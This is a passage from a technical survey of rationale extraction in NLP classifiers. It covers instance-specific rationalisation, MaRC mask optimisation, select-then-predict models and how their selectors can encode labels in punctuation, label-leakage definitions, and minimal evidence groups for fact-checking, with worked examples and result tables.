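Technical settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Bastings and colleagues measured their effect on precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. With one planted token in short film reviews and a BERT classifier, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.29 with a baseline of zeros and 0.71 with a baseline of mask tokens. A plain gradient, without multiplication by the input, had a precision of 0.99 when the researchers reduced each token's list of gradients to one number by taking the list's length as a vector, but little more than 0.4 when they averaged its entries.

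Precision often fell when the label depended on a combination of two planted tokens, which could be up to 50 tokens apart. On longer film reviews, LIME's precision for BERT fell from 0.99 with one token to 0.77 with two. For the LSTM, input-times-gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.35. The plain gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.50, so its top two tokens included, on average, only one of the planted pair.

### From scores to a highlight

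The usual way to turn scores into a rationale is to take the k highest-scoring tokens, wherever they are. The alternative is to take the contiguous span of k tokens with the highest total score. Suppose that a method scores the negative review "Dull plot, and the jokes are not funny" as follows: 0.5 for "dull", 0.1 for "plot", 0.3 for "not", 0.35 for "funny" and zero for the rest. With k = 2, the top tokens are "dull" and "funny", which read oddly together because "funny" appears without "not". The best span is "not funny", with a total of 0.65 against 0.6 for "dull plot". It makes sense on its own but omits "dull", the highest-scoring word in the review.

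### Choosing the method, length and type for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras argue that no single scoring method, length or type of highlight suits every text in a dataset. Their procedure, instance-specific rationalisation (ISR), makes these choices separately for each text:

1. Score all tokens with each of the six methods.
2. From each set of scores, form candidate rationales of both types (top tokens and best stretch) and of many lengths, up to a cap.
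3. Mask each candidate in the full text, run the classifier on what remains, and measure how far its output has shifted.
4. Keep the candidate that caused the largest shift.

To save time, they increased the length in steps of 2% of the text. With a cap of 20%, a long text has ten possible lengths, which combine with two types and six methods to give 120 candidates. On MultiRC, the larger steps cut the search for top tokens from 3.07 to 0.51 seconds per text and lowered comprehensiveness by only 0.01.

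Their main measure of the shift was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of all classes before and after masking. If P is the original set of probabilities, Q the new one and M their average, then

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M), summed over the classes

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. If masking one candidate lowers this to 0.55 and masking another lowers it to 0.75, the divergences are about 0.08 and 0.02 (with natural logarithms), so ISR ranks the first higher. But the divergence doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell. A candidate whose removal raised the probability to 1.00 would have a divergence of about 0.04 and rank above the second candidate, even though its words were evidence against the label. Using the drop in the predicted class's probability would avoid this, and it worked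 about equally well in their tests.

The texts in the four test datasets differ greatly in length. SST consists of single sentences from film reviews, which average 18 words. AG consists of short news items (36 words on average), and the task is to sort them by topic. Evidence Inference contains abstracts of medical trials (363 words on average), and the task is to say how a treatment affected an outcome. MultiRC texts average 305 words. The classifiers were BERT for SST and AG, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers for Evidence Inference, and RoBERTa for MultiRC. Rationales could cover at most 20% of a text, or 10% in Evidence Inference.

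The table compares ISR, when it selects the scoring method, length and type, with the highest score any single scoring method achieved at a fixed length and type. Both scores are normalised so that higher is better, and the best fixed setting can differ between the two scores.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: best fixed setting | Comprehensiveness: ISR | Sufficiency: best fixed setting | Sufficiency: ISR |
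|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST** | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| **AG** | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| **Evidence Inference** | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| **MultiRC** | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Comprehensiveness rose on all four datasets, and sufficiency fell on all four. ISR did better in 18 of 24 comparisons, but those compared it with each of the six scoring methods in turn, including the weak ones, and ISR chose only the scoring method. Someone who already knew the best fixed setting for sufficiency would have got worse sufficiency by switching to ISR.

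The conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness is clearest in the medical abstracts, where the best single stretch had a sufficiency of 0.85 and a comprehensiveness of 0.55, while the best set of top tokens had 0.43 and 0.80. This is probably because one connected stretch can state a trial's finding by itself, whereas removing scattered tokens damages clues throughout the abstract. ISR scores candidates by the effect of removing them, so it mostly gave up sufficiency for comprehensiveness.

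ISR's rationales were also shorter than the cap, at about 16% of the text on SST and AG, 15% on MultiRC and 7% on Evidence Inference. A short candidate can be chosen over a longer one because masking more words sometimes moves the output back towards the original label. Shorter rationales usually preserved less of the output, which explains part of the loss in sufficiency.

For one medical abstract, the classifier wrongly predicted that an outcome had "increased significantly" at 12 months. A fixed-length rationale included the statement that there was no difference at 12 months, while ISR's shorter rationale ended with the better results at 3 months. Both had perfect scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Chrysostomou and Aletras prefer the shorter one because it relates directly to the prediction. They may be right, but since the scores were the same, their preference is a judgment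 about what makes sense to a reader.

ISR can highlight one stretch or a scatter of top tokens, but it cannot deliberately look for two or three complete phrases.

### MaRC: optimising a mask

Marc Brinner and Sina Zarrieß designed MaRC ("mask-based rationale creation") to find several connected stretches of text. As they explain in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, MaRC needs no separate scoring method. It starts with a mask that keeps nearly all of the text and adjusts the mask through hundreds of runs of the classifier.

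The mask is soft, meaning that each word i has a value λ_i anywhere between 0 and 1. MaRC uses it to blend the word's embedding x_i with the embedding b_i of a padding token, a filler that programs add to make texts equally long:

x̃_i = λ_i x_i + (1 − λ_i) b_i

A value of 1 keeps the word, 0 replaces it with filler, and 0.7 gives a mixture of 70% word and 30% filler. No real text contains such a mixture, but it allows the program to compute gradients and improve the mask gradually. Trying every combination of kept and removed words would be impossible for all but very short texts.

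The sufficiency term is −log p(c | x̃), where c is the class to explain. It is small when the classifier gives that class a high probability on the masked text. This term alone would be satisfied with a few strong words, because the classifier needs no others. MaRC therefore also builds the complement, which keeps what the mask hides and hides what it keeps:

x̃ᶜ_i = (1 − λ_i) x_i + λ_i b_i

The complement term, log p(c | x̃ᶜ), falls as the classifier becomes less confident in class c given only the text outside the rationale. If the rationale includes "dull" but leaves out "not funny", the classifier can still identify the review as negative from the remaining text, so minimising this term favours adding "not funny" to the rationale as well.

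A mask that keeps the whole text could do well on both terms. The length penalty, α_λ × (average of λ)², prevents this. Because the average is squared, the penalty is steep for masks that keep most of a text and mild for those that keep little.

The last component favours connected stretches. MaRC does not adjust the λ values directly. It gives each word a weight w_i and a width σ_i, and spreads the weight over the neighbouring words in the shape of a bell curve, or Gaussian. The influence of word i on word j is

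w_i × exp(−d(i,j)²/σ_i)

where d(i,j) is the distance between them in words. MaRC adds up all the influences on word j and converts the total into λ_j with the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that "funny" has a weight of 2 and a width of 2, and all other weights are zero. Then "funny" has a mask value of 0.88, the words beside it 0.77, and those two places away 0.57. With a width of 0.2, the neighbours would get only 0.50, the value for a total of zero. To hide a word, the optimiser has to push the weights around it below zero.

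A further term, −α_σ × (average of log σ), rewards large widths. It encourages neighbouring words to share similar values, but a sharp boundary remains possible if the other terms favour it strongly enough. The full objective is to choose w and σ so as to minimise

−log p(c | x̃) + log p(c | x̃ᶜ) + α_λ × (average of λ)² − α_σ × (average of log σ)

For film reviews, α_λ was 1 and α_σ was 1.2. If a mask has an average value of 0.3 and all widths at 2, and the class has a probability of 0.80 on the masked text and 0.55 on the complement, the four terms are 0.22, −0.60, 0.09 and −0.83, which add up to −1.12. A mask averaging 0.95 with the same widths might give probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50. Its total would be higher, at −0.52, mostly because of the length penalty, so the shorter mask is better.

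The sufficiency term cannot fall below zero, which it reaches when the probability is 1, but the complement term has no lower limit. Reducing the complement's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 improves the total by 2.3, as much as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01. The optimiser can therefore keep improving the total long after the label has changed by making the leftover text look more like the opposite class, for example by hiding "not" in "Dull, not funny".

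Networks can also respond erratically to the artificial inputs that this optimisation produces. To limit this, Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise to the blended embeddings and set a few random mask values to 0 or 1 at each step. They chose the settings by looking at how coherent the highlights were on other reviews. They split texts longer than 510 tokens into overlapping segments, each with its own mask, so the objective never covers a whole long review. Generating one explanation for BERT takes up to two or three minutes.

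The test of MaRC used a BERT classifier with 96.5% accuracy and 200 film reviews in which annotators had marked about 31% of the words. In the table below, word F1 measures overlap with the annotators' words. Passage F1 counts a marked passage as found only if its overlap with an extracted passage is more than half of the text the two cover together. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are averages of the raw drops over 19 lengths, so lower sufficiency is better. Occlusion masks five tokens at a time and records the change. Shapley sampling adds tokens to a blank text in random order and averages the change each one causes.

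| Method | Word F1 | Passage F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MaRC** | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| **Occlusion** | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| **LIME** | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| **Shapley sampling** | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| **MaRC without the complement term** | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
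| **MaRC without the length penalty** | 0.349 | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.266 |
| **MaRC without the reward for width** | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |

MaRC matched the annotators' passages better than the other methods did, but still missed most of them. Choosing the settings by eye may account for some of this agreement. MaRC scored well on faithfulness, but not highest. Removing the reward for width slightly raised comprehensiveness but cut passage F1 by almost half, so favoring readable stretches slightly lowered measured faithfulness.

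Brinner and Zarrieß call the high scores of Shapley sampling unsurprising, because it computes its values in much the same way as the tests do. The same applies to MaRC.

### When a method optimises its own test

ISR selects rationales by nearly the same property that comprehensiveness measures, and MaRC's first two terms use the two probabilities that determine sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their high scores on these metrics are therefore partly a result of how they select rationales. Without the complement term, MaRC's comprehensiveness falls from 0.518 to 0.304, well below LIME's. ISR's score similarly depends on having many candidates to choose from. On Evidence Inference, leaving scaled attention out of the pool lowered ISR's comprehensiveness from 0.84 to 0.70.

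Searching over sets of tokens can produce good rationales without a method for scoring individual tokens. Hase and colleagues used a random search that draws random sets of tokens, runs the classifier on each and keeps the best set. With about 1,000 runs per explanation, it beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 percentage points. A more systematic search, which started from ten random sets and kept small changes that improved the score, did better still.

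Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, defend this kind of optimisation. They argue that if sufficiency and comprehensiveness represent the quality of an explanation, it makes more sense to search for the best score than to use LIME and hope for a good one. Their beam search ranks words from the top down. It tries each word in first place, keeps the most promising partial rankings, extends each by one word, and repeats this until every word is ranked. On film review sentences with a RoBERTa classifier, it reached an average comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME. The fastest version, which keeps only one partial ranking, also beat LIME on both metrics and took less than a tenth of the time.

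This reflects a general point that they call the duality of definition and evaluation. Any score can define an explanation, namely the one that maximises it. This is legitimate, just as a route planner can minimise the same distance that the odometer later measures. If ISR's rationale means "of all the candidates tried, removing this one changed the output most", then it is accurate, and a high comprehensiveness score confirms that the search worked.

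But the score can no longer show that one method is more faithful than another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem for a different test, which checks whether token scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for a baseline. Methods designed to have this property pass trivially, and the test penalises all others. Zhou and Shah note that the duality also works in reverse. Any method wins if the score measures closeness to that method's own output, so something other than the score has to justify the definition.

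One justification for a property is that it answers the user's question. As Shanklin and colleagues argue, a highlight alone does not show what is being claimed about the highlighted text. Existing methods already seem to support different claims. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that some methods for large language models select compact evidence that is enough to produce the output, while others select broad evidence whose removal affects it. ISR suits a user who wants to know what the output depended on. Its poor sufficiency on the medical abstracts makes it a bad choice for someone who wants a passage that would have produced the same output alone.

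The definition also works only if the classifier's response to cut-up text is meaningful. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a detector to a BERT classifier that distinguished between full reviews, rationales and reviews without their rationales, and returned extreme probabilities for the last two. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the highlights and the accuracy on full reviews stayed the same. Even random highlights reached 0.65. Ordinary classifiers don't contain such a detector, but an optimiser may still exploit their odd reactions to incomplete text.

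This is why Hase and colleagues recommend optimising the scores only for classifiers that have also trained on incomplete texts. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* similarly argues that training on masked text makes it legitimate to search for the most faithful explanation. The experiments with ISR and MaRC used ordinary classifiers. As Brinner and Zarrieß point out, BERT's training does include padding tokens. However, these normally come after the end of a text, and half-blended words never occur in training.

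Independent evidence could show whether an optimised rationale reveals anything beyond the property it was optimised for. Zhou and Shah looked for it in several ways. They scored their rankings on other measures, including the share of words they had to remove, in order of importance, before the label changed. This share was 25.2% for their search and 28.1% for LIME. They also shuffled the rankings slightly, which should quickly erase the advantage of a ranking that exploits quirks of the classifier. Their scores fell somewhat faster than those of other methods but stayed at or near the top. Both checks rely on removing words, so they share the main weakness of the original scores.

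Planted clues are a harder test because the method has no access to the right answer. Zhou and Shah gave film review sentences random labels, then inserted or replaced text so that only these changes predicted the label. Their search and LIME both found every word inserted on its own. When only positive examples contained an inserted sentence, their search found 92% of the sentence's words, against 84% for LIME. When both classes had inserted sentences, LIME did better, with 72% against 67%. They attribute the difference to the effect of deleting the sentence, which produces a typical negative example in the first case but a text that belongs to neither class in the second.

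Neither ISR nor MaRC was given such a test in its original paper. For ISR, the best available check is still sufficiency, on which it did worse than the best fixed settings. MaRC's agreement with annotators is independent of its objective, but it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Replacing a highlighted phrase with a natural alternative, as in the swap of "Iran" for "Hawaii", would test both methods on complete sentences, without the filler they were optimised on.

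Zhou and Shah prefer to measure whether explanations help people with a practical task, such as finding shortcuts in a classifier before its release. This avoids the circularity, and usefulness may be most of what a developer cares about. But an explanation can improve users' decisions without reflecting the model's reasoning, as the highlighted punctuation marks did. A test of usefulness comes closer to measuring faithfulness if the task is to predict what the classifier will do when someone changes the text.

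## Models that select text before they predict

Post hoc methods must identify which words a trained classifier relied on, and tests of the results depend on how that classifier reacts to incomplete text. A select-then-predict model is designed to avoid both problems by splitting the work between a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the text and picks a few words as the rationale. The predictor receives only those words and assigns the label, so no test is needed to show that it ignored the rest.

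Lei and colleagues introduced this design with their beer reviews, whose ratings they scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their selector computes a selection probability for each word and then draws a mask z of ones and zeros. Training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to minimise

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × Σ z_t + λ₂ × Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first sum counts the selected words, and the second counts the switches between selected and unselected words. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.01, selecting a five-word phrase in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, while selecting five isolated words adds 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The isolated words are worth selecting only if they reduce the squared error by at least 0.08 more than the phrase does.

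### Training with a yes-or-no mask

Neural networks learn through small adjustments, but these usually leave a hard mask unchanged. Raising a word's selection probability from 0.30 to 0.31, for example, rarely changes the mask, and when it does, the word switches fully in or out. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would solve this, but a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks. The beer reviews average 145 words, and a review of that length has more than 10⁴³ masks.

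Lei and colleagues therefore drew a few masks per review and estimated the gradient from those:

gradient for the selector = average of [cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x)/∂θ]

Here θ stands for the selector's adjustable values and p(z | x) for the probability of drawing mask z for text x. Following this gradient shifts probability from masks with high loss to masks with low loss. The estimate is noisy because the loss measures how well a whole mask did, without separating the contribution of each word.

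Later researchers looked for smoother substitutes. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used the Gumbel trick, which replaces the random draw with an approximation that gradients can pass through. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) drew each mask value from a distribution over the range from 0 to 1 that often gives exactly 0 or 1.

Neither kind of training is easy with larger networks. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both designs with BERT. On single sentences from film reviews, one version of Lei and colleagues' model scored from 0.49 to 0.83 depending on the random starting values. Both designs also tended to select the whole text or nothing at all, so the researchers had to fix the length of the selection.

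Their own method, FRESH, gives up joint training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score its input tokens with any feature attribution method, such as attention weights or gradients.
2. Turn the scores into a highlight of fixed length, either the top tokens or the best single stretch.
3. Train a second classifier on the highlights alone, and use it for the final predictions.

The table gives the best result for each approach. The score is an F1 that weights all classes equally, with 1 as the maximum.

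| Dataset | Share of text selected | Full text | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST** | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| **AG** | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| **Evidence Inference** | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| **Film reviews** | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| **MultiRC** | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Jain and colleagues call the highlights faithful by construction. The second classifier sees only the highlight, so the scores used to select it in the first step don't have to be faithful to anything. But the highlight explains nothing about the first classifier. FRESH therefore cannot explain a model that is already in use, and the classifier that replaces it can be considerably less accurate. On SST, the error nearly doubles, from 0.10 to 0.19.

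### A comma that means "positive"

The reviews "It was great fun, start to finish." and "It was dull, start to finish." both contain a comma and a full stop. A selector could read each review in full, decide on the label, and pass only the comma to the predictor if the review is positive or only the full stop if it is negative. The predictor would soon learn that a comma means "positive", and it would be right whenever the selector was right.

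The penalty formula even favours this arrangement. With both weights at 0.01, selecting "great fun" adds a penalty of 0.04, for two words and two switches, while selecting the comma adds 0.03. The rationale is still "faithful by construction", since the comma was the only thing the predictor received, and swapping it for a full stop would change the label. But a person who sees a highlighted comma doesn't learn that the review is positive because of "great fun".

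Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) named this failure degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They found a likely case when they trained Lei and colleagues' model to judge comments on a beer's appearance. The model tended to select colour words such as "yellow" or "dark-brown". Most of these comments begin with a colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal praise and others to signal criticism. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full comments.

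To rule out such codes, they set three conditions for a rationale R, where X is the text, Y its true label and Rᶜ the leftover words:

- **Sufficiency:** R predicts the label as well as the full text does, so p(Y | R) = p(Y | X).
- **Comprehensiveness:** the leftover words leave more uncertainty about the label, by at least a margin h, so H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h. The entropy H measures uncertainty.
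- **Compactness:** R contains at most a set number of words and switches.

The first two conditions have the same names as the *ERASER* scores but concern the true label, whereas the scores depend on the output of one trained model. Namazov and colleagues note that MaRC's objective derives from the same three conditions.

The comma meets the first and third conditions but fails the second, because the leftover words, "It was great fun start to finish", still reveal the label. Yu and colleagues enforce the second condition with a third player, a network trained to predict the label from the leftover words. If L is the predictor's error and Lᶜ the third player's, the selector incurs a penalty of max(0, L − Lᶜ + h). Suppose h is 0.5 and L is 0.1. If "great fun" is among the leftover words and the third player's error is 0.2, the penalty is 0.4. Once the selector includes "great fun" in the rationale,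 the third player does no better than chance, its error rises to about 0.69, and the penalty falls to zero.

Their experiments show that a predictor can be accurate even when the selector passes it the label in code. In one design, the selector received the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. On comments about appearance, the predictor then reached 87.0% accuracy, almost the same as with the full text (87.1%). But another classifier reached 85.8% on the leftover words, more than the 83.1% it reached when words were removed at random, so the selector had apparently left out informative words. With the third player, accuracy was 85.3% on the selected words and 73.6% on the leftovers. These networks were LSTMs, and the rationales averaged eight words.

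The third player discourages the selector from sending only a code, but it cannot stop the selector from adding a code to a good rationale. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that passes on all the informative words, plus one opening word for positive texts or two for negative ones. In the film example, the selector could send "great fun" and the comma. The remaining text is then uninformative, but the predictor can still rely on the comma alone. In one respect this is worse than sending only the code, because the highlight now looks sensible.

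### Evidence from trained models

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, a method with a jointly trained selector and predictor, on images of handwritten digits and allowed the selector to pass only one pixel to the predictor. The predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel's brightness could not reveal so much, but its position could if the selector had already recognised the digit. They also prove that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution to the training objective selects at most one feature.

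Their test for such codes uses an independent evaluator that estimates what the selected features reveal by themselves. It cannot learn a code because it is trained on random subsets of the input. Given the single pixels that L2X selected, the evaluator identified the correct digit 11.4% of the time, about chance for ten digits. ROAR would miss the problem because it trains new models on the selector's output, and these could learn the code too.

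REAL-X applies the same idea as a remedy, training the predictor itself only on random subsets of features. It reached 93.8% accuracy on the digits, and the independent evaluator reached 86.7% using the features REAL-X selected. REAL-X also more reliably selects features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts a patient's survival; otherwise, a chest X-ray might. A jointly trained selector can use the troponin value to choose a scan but pass on only the scan, because the predictor can infer from that choice whether troponin was abnormal. On artificial data with this structure, three jointly trained methods selected the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X selected it in every case.

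For text, Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether a classifier could guess a model's label from the mask alone, without the words. On long film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model and 54.2% for FRESH. On four-way news topics, where chance is 25%, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%. FRESH was usually closer to chance, as expected without joint training, but its second classifier still learns from whatever patterns the highlights contain. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the predictors used the masks in this way. A mask can also correlate with the label without the selector encoding the label in it, for instance if critics place their verdict earlier in negative reviews than in positive ones.

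More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show a model that selected a full stop as the rationale for its positive judgment of a beer's appearance. In another experiment, they had a selector pick a random 10% of each beer review and trained a predictor on these fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that selection can create a link between meaningless words and labels even if the original data contain none. However, the high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so the predictor may have memorised the fragments.

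Their countermeasure is an attacker, a second selector that searches a negative review for text the predictor will classify as positive. In the film example, it would select the comma from "It was dull, start to finish." The predictor then learns to give both classes equal probability for whatever the attacker selects. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor still largely treats real praise as positive, even though the attacker can select it from negative reviews. If such praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor is trained on it with a target of 1 at least as often as with a target of 0.5, so its estimate settles at 0.75 or higher.

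With small recurrent networks and about 10% of the text selected, adding the attacker raised F1 overlap with annotators' highlights from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service. On the other four beer and hotel tasks, the gains were between 2.9 and 4.8 points. When Liu and colleagues added the attacker to a stronger method, in which the selector and the predictor share part of their network, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.9 points. Each text result comes from a single random seed. The attacker nearly always fooled ordinary predictors but fooled those trained to resist it only about half the time. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker can succeed by finding real praise in a mixed review and because the resistant predictors had trained against the same attack.

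In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that better language models selected worse rationales. On comments about a beer's aroma, Lei and colleagues' design had an overlap score of 41.8 when built with a one-layer recurrent network and 32.0 when built with BERT. They attribute the lower score to BERT mixing information between tokens, which makes the tokens of a text so similar by the last layer that it is hard for the selector to separate informative words from meaningless ones.

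They also counted reviews that BERT labelled correctly from a poor selection, meaning one that covered at most a fifth of the annotators' words and consisted largely of punctuation and function words. The share was 48% if "largely" meant at least 30% of the selection, which ordinary prose easily reaches, and 12% if it meant at least half. In their own method, the early layers of a single language model select text and the later layers predict the label. The method drops irrelevant tokens along the way and uses the full text to guide the predictor during training. Its overlap scores were up to 17% higher than those of earlier methods built on language models.

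### When the selector has already decided

A selector can mislead without using a code. In the full version of Jacovi and Goldberg's Iran example, the selector has learned to imitate human highlights. It predicts a negative label because of the word "Iran", but gives the predictor "disappointed", which people would find more acceptable. Suppose that only 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, since many critics write "not disappointed". If the selector passes the word to the predictor only after predicting a negative label, nearly every "disappointed" the predictor receives comes from a negative review. The predictor can then rely completely on that word. The highlight is plausible and faithful to the predictor, even though the decision depended on "Iran".

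Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turn this into a definition. A selector leaks the label if knowing that it chose these words changes the probability of the label, compared with knowing only the words:

no label leakage: p(y | selected words) = p(y | selected words, and the selector chose exactly these)

In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is close to 1. They prove that a selector avoids leaking information about the label and the unselected text only if its choice never depends on the label or that text. REAL-X does not meet this standard because its selector reads the whole text. Its predictor cannot learn a code, but the selector can still predict a label first and then select words that lead to the same label.

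The standard is extremely strict. A selector that always picks the strongest word in a review also fails, because choosing "decent" reveals that the review contains nothing stronger. Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method meets the standard by uncovering the input in rounds. Each choice is final and depends only on what earlier rounds revealed, so the first choice follows the same rule for every input. This could work well for a table of medical measurements, where the first column to check is often obvious. But the decisive phrase in a review can be anywhere, and a selector that can't read the text before choosing has to uncover a lot of irrelevant words to find it.

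Zheng and colleagues argue more broadly that if nobody understands why the selector chose a passage, accepting that passage as an explanation is no better than accepting an ordinary classifier's label. Jain and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that FRESH cannot readily show why it selected a particular rationale.

To see how predictable selectors are, Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". When the predicted label stayed the same, the rationale changed in 23% of cases for a model like Lei and colleagues' and in 34% for a model like Bastings, Aziz and Titov's. In the second model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing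 would achieve.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose predicting before selecting. In their predict-select-verify scheme, the predictor labels the full text, the selector finds a passage, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the passage the same label. The selector cannot influence the original label because it is set before selection, and accuracy does not suffer. But this is post hoc extraction with a sufficiency test, so the predictor again receives unfamiliar input when it labels the passage. Jacovi and Goldberg try to reduce this problem by also training the predictor on randomly highlighted texts.

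Zheng and colleagues would keep selection first and have the selector gather evidence for every possible label before the model predicts one. That would justify the claim that the selected passage is the basis of the decision. Predict-select-verify supports only the weaker claim that the passage is enough to produce the same label, which may also be true of many other passages. For now the weaker claim is more useful, because anyone who can run the model can check it, while checking the stronger one requires an understanding of the selector that nobody has.

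### Tasks without a self-sufficient passage

Even a faithful selector needs a passage that can replace the whole text, and some tasks don't have one. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question that asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". No words in the question explain why the answer is "have fun", so a reader has to know that eating with friends is usually enjoyable.

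One study tested explanations that people had written in their own words, using T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. One version of the model received only the explanation and any answer options, and another also received the question. Seeing the question raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% on one edition of a set of common-sense questions and from 68.6% to 80.8% on another. On SNLI, the gain was only about one point, probably because the annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. These figures do not directly measure highlights, but highlights can only repeat the input, so they are even less likely to supply the missing knowledge.

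Labels that depend on the absence of something cause a different problem. For a harmless comment in WikiAttack, the natural choice is to select no text, and a predictor can learn that an empty selection means "no attack". Jacovi and Goldberg count this among the misleading codes, since the selector must have read the whole comment and found no insult. But this code is hard to avoid, because the only faithful rationale for "no attack" is the entire comment.

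## One rationale or several

Some texts have no passage that can replace the whole, but others have several. A film review might complain about a dull plot in its first line and a tedious ending in its last, and a classifier might label it negative because of either remark. "Multiple rationales" can refer to this situation or to three others:

- Alternatives are passages that are each enough for the label.
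- Joint parts are passages that are enough only together.
- Class-wise and aspect-wise rationales belong to different outputs. One passage might support "positive" and another "negative", or one might explain a beer's rating for aroma and another its rating for appearance.
- Fragments are separate stretches of text that a single mask keeps.

The number of fragments in a highlight does not show how they relate to each other. When a mask keeps two sentences, they may be alternatives that each support the decision alone, joint parts that support it only together, or one useful sentence and some padding. The difference matters to anyone who wants to challenge a decision, because discrediting one passage is enough if the two are joint parts but changes nothing if they are alternatives.

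### Evidence sets in fact-checking

Fact-checkers often need several sentences to verify a claim, and more than one combination may work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, call a set of sentences a minimal evidence group if it fully supports a claim and contains nothing redundant. Suppose the claim is that a Danish engineer designed a bridge that opened in 1932. Two sentences in different places identify the designer as Danish, and a third gives the opening year. Either sentence about nationality forms a group with the sentence about the year. Both sentences in a group are needed to verify the claim, but either group is enough, and the two groups overlap because they share the sentence about the year.

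Training data often lose this structure. FEVER contains evidence groups from several annotators, some of them possibly redundant, while annotators of SciFact, a collection of biomedical claims, were told to mark minimal groups. But Li and colleagues point out that researchers usually merge all the groups for a claim when they train models on these datasets. Scoring extracted rationales against a merged list would give odd results. For the bridge, the list contains all three sentences. A rationale made of the year sentence and one nationality sentence has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.8. A rationale made of the two nationality sentences also has an F1 of 0.8, although it leaves out the year and cannot support the claim.

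The annotations are also incomplete. Li and colleagues observe that people are good at finding one plausible group but struggle to find them all, that different annotators propose different groups, and that annotators tend to add sentences for context. There may therefore be alternatives that the data doesn't include.

In some tasks, one piece of evidence is rarely enough. For *MiniVer-V* (2026), a study of fact-checking for short videos, annotators marked a minimal set of evidence for each of 195 samples. Only 16.4% of these sets had a single unit, and the average set had 3.74 of about 28 available units. Sets were largest, averaging 4.58 units, when the verdict was that the evidence could not settle the claim, because annotators had to show that no small set would settle it.

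To find evidence groups automatically, Li and colleagues used a language model to classify each sentence as supporting a claim fully, partly or not at all. Their program then combined partly supporting sentences into pairs, then into larger sets, until a set fully supported the claim. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, 59.1% of the top proposals for SciFact claims exactly matched an annotated group, compared with 24.3% when the model produced the group in one step. The program stops at the smallest size that works, so if one sentence is enough, it never finds a pair that would also be enough.

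These groups show what supports a claim, which is not necessarily what a classifier relied on. To find out whether a classifier treats two passages as alternatives or as parts of one rationale, researchers have to run it on each passage separately.

### Two classifiers with the same scores

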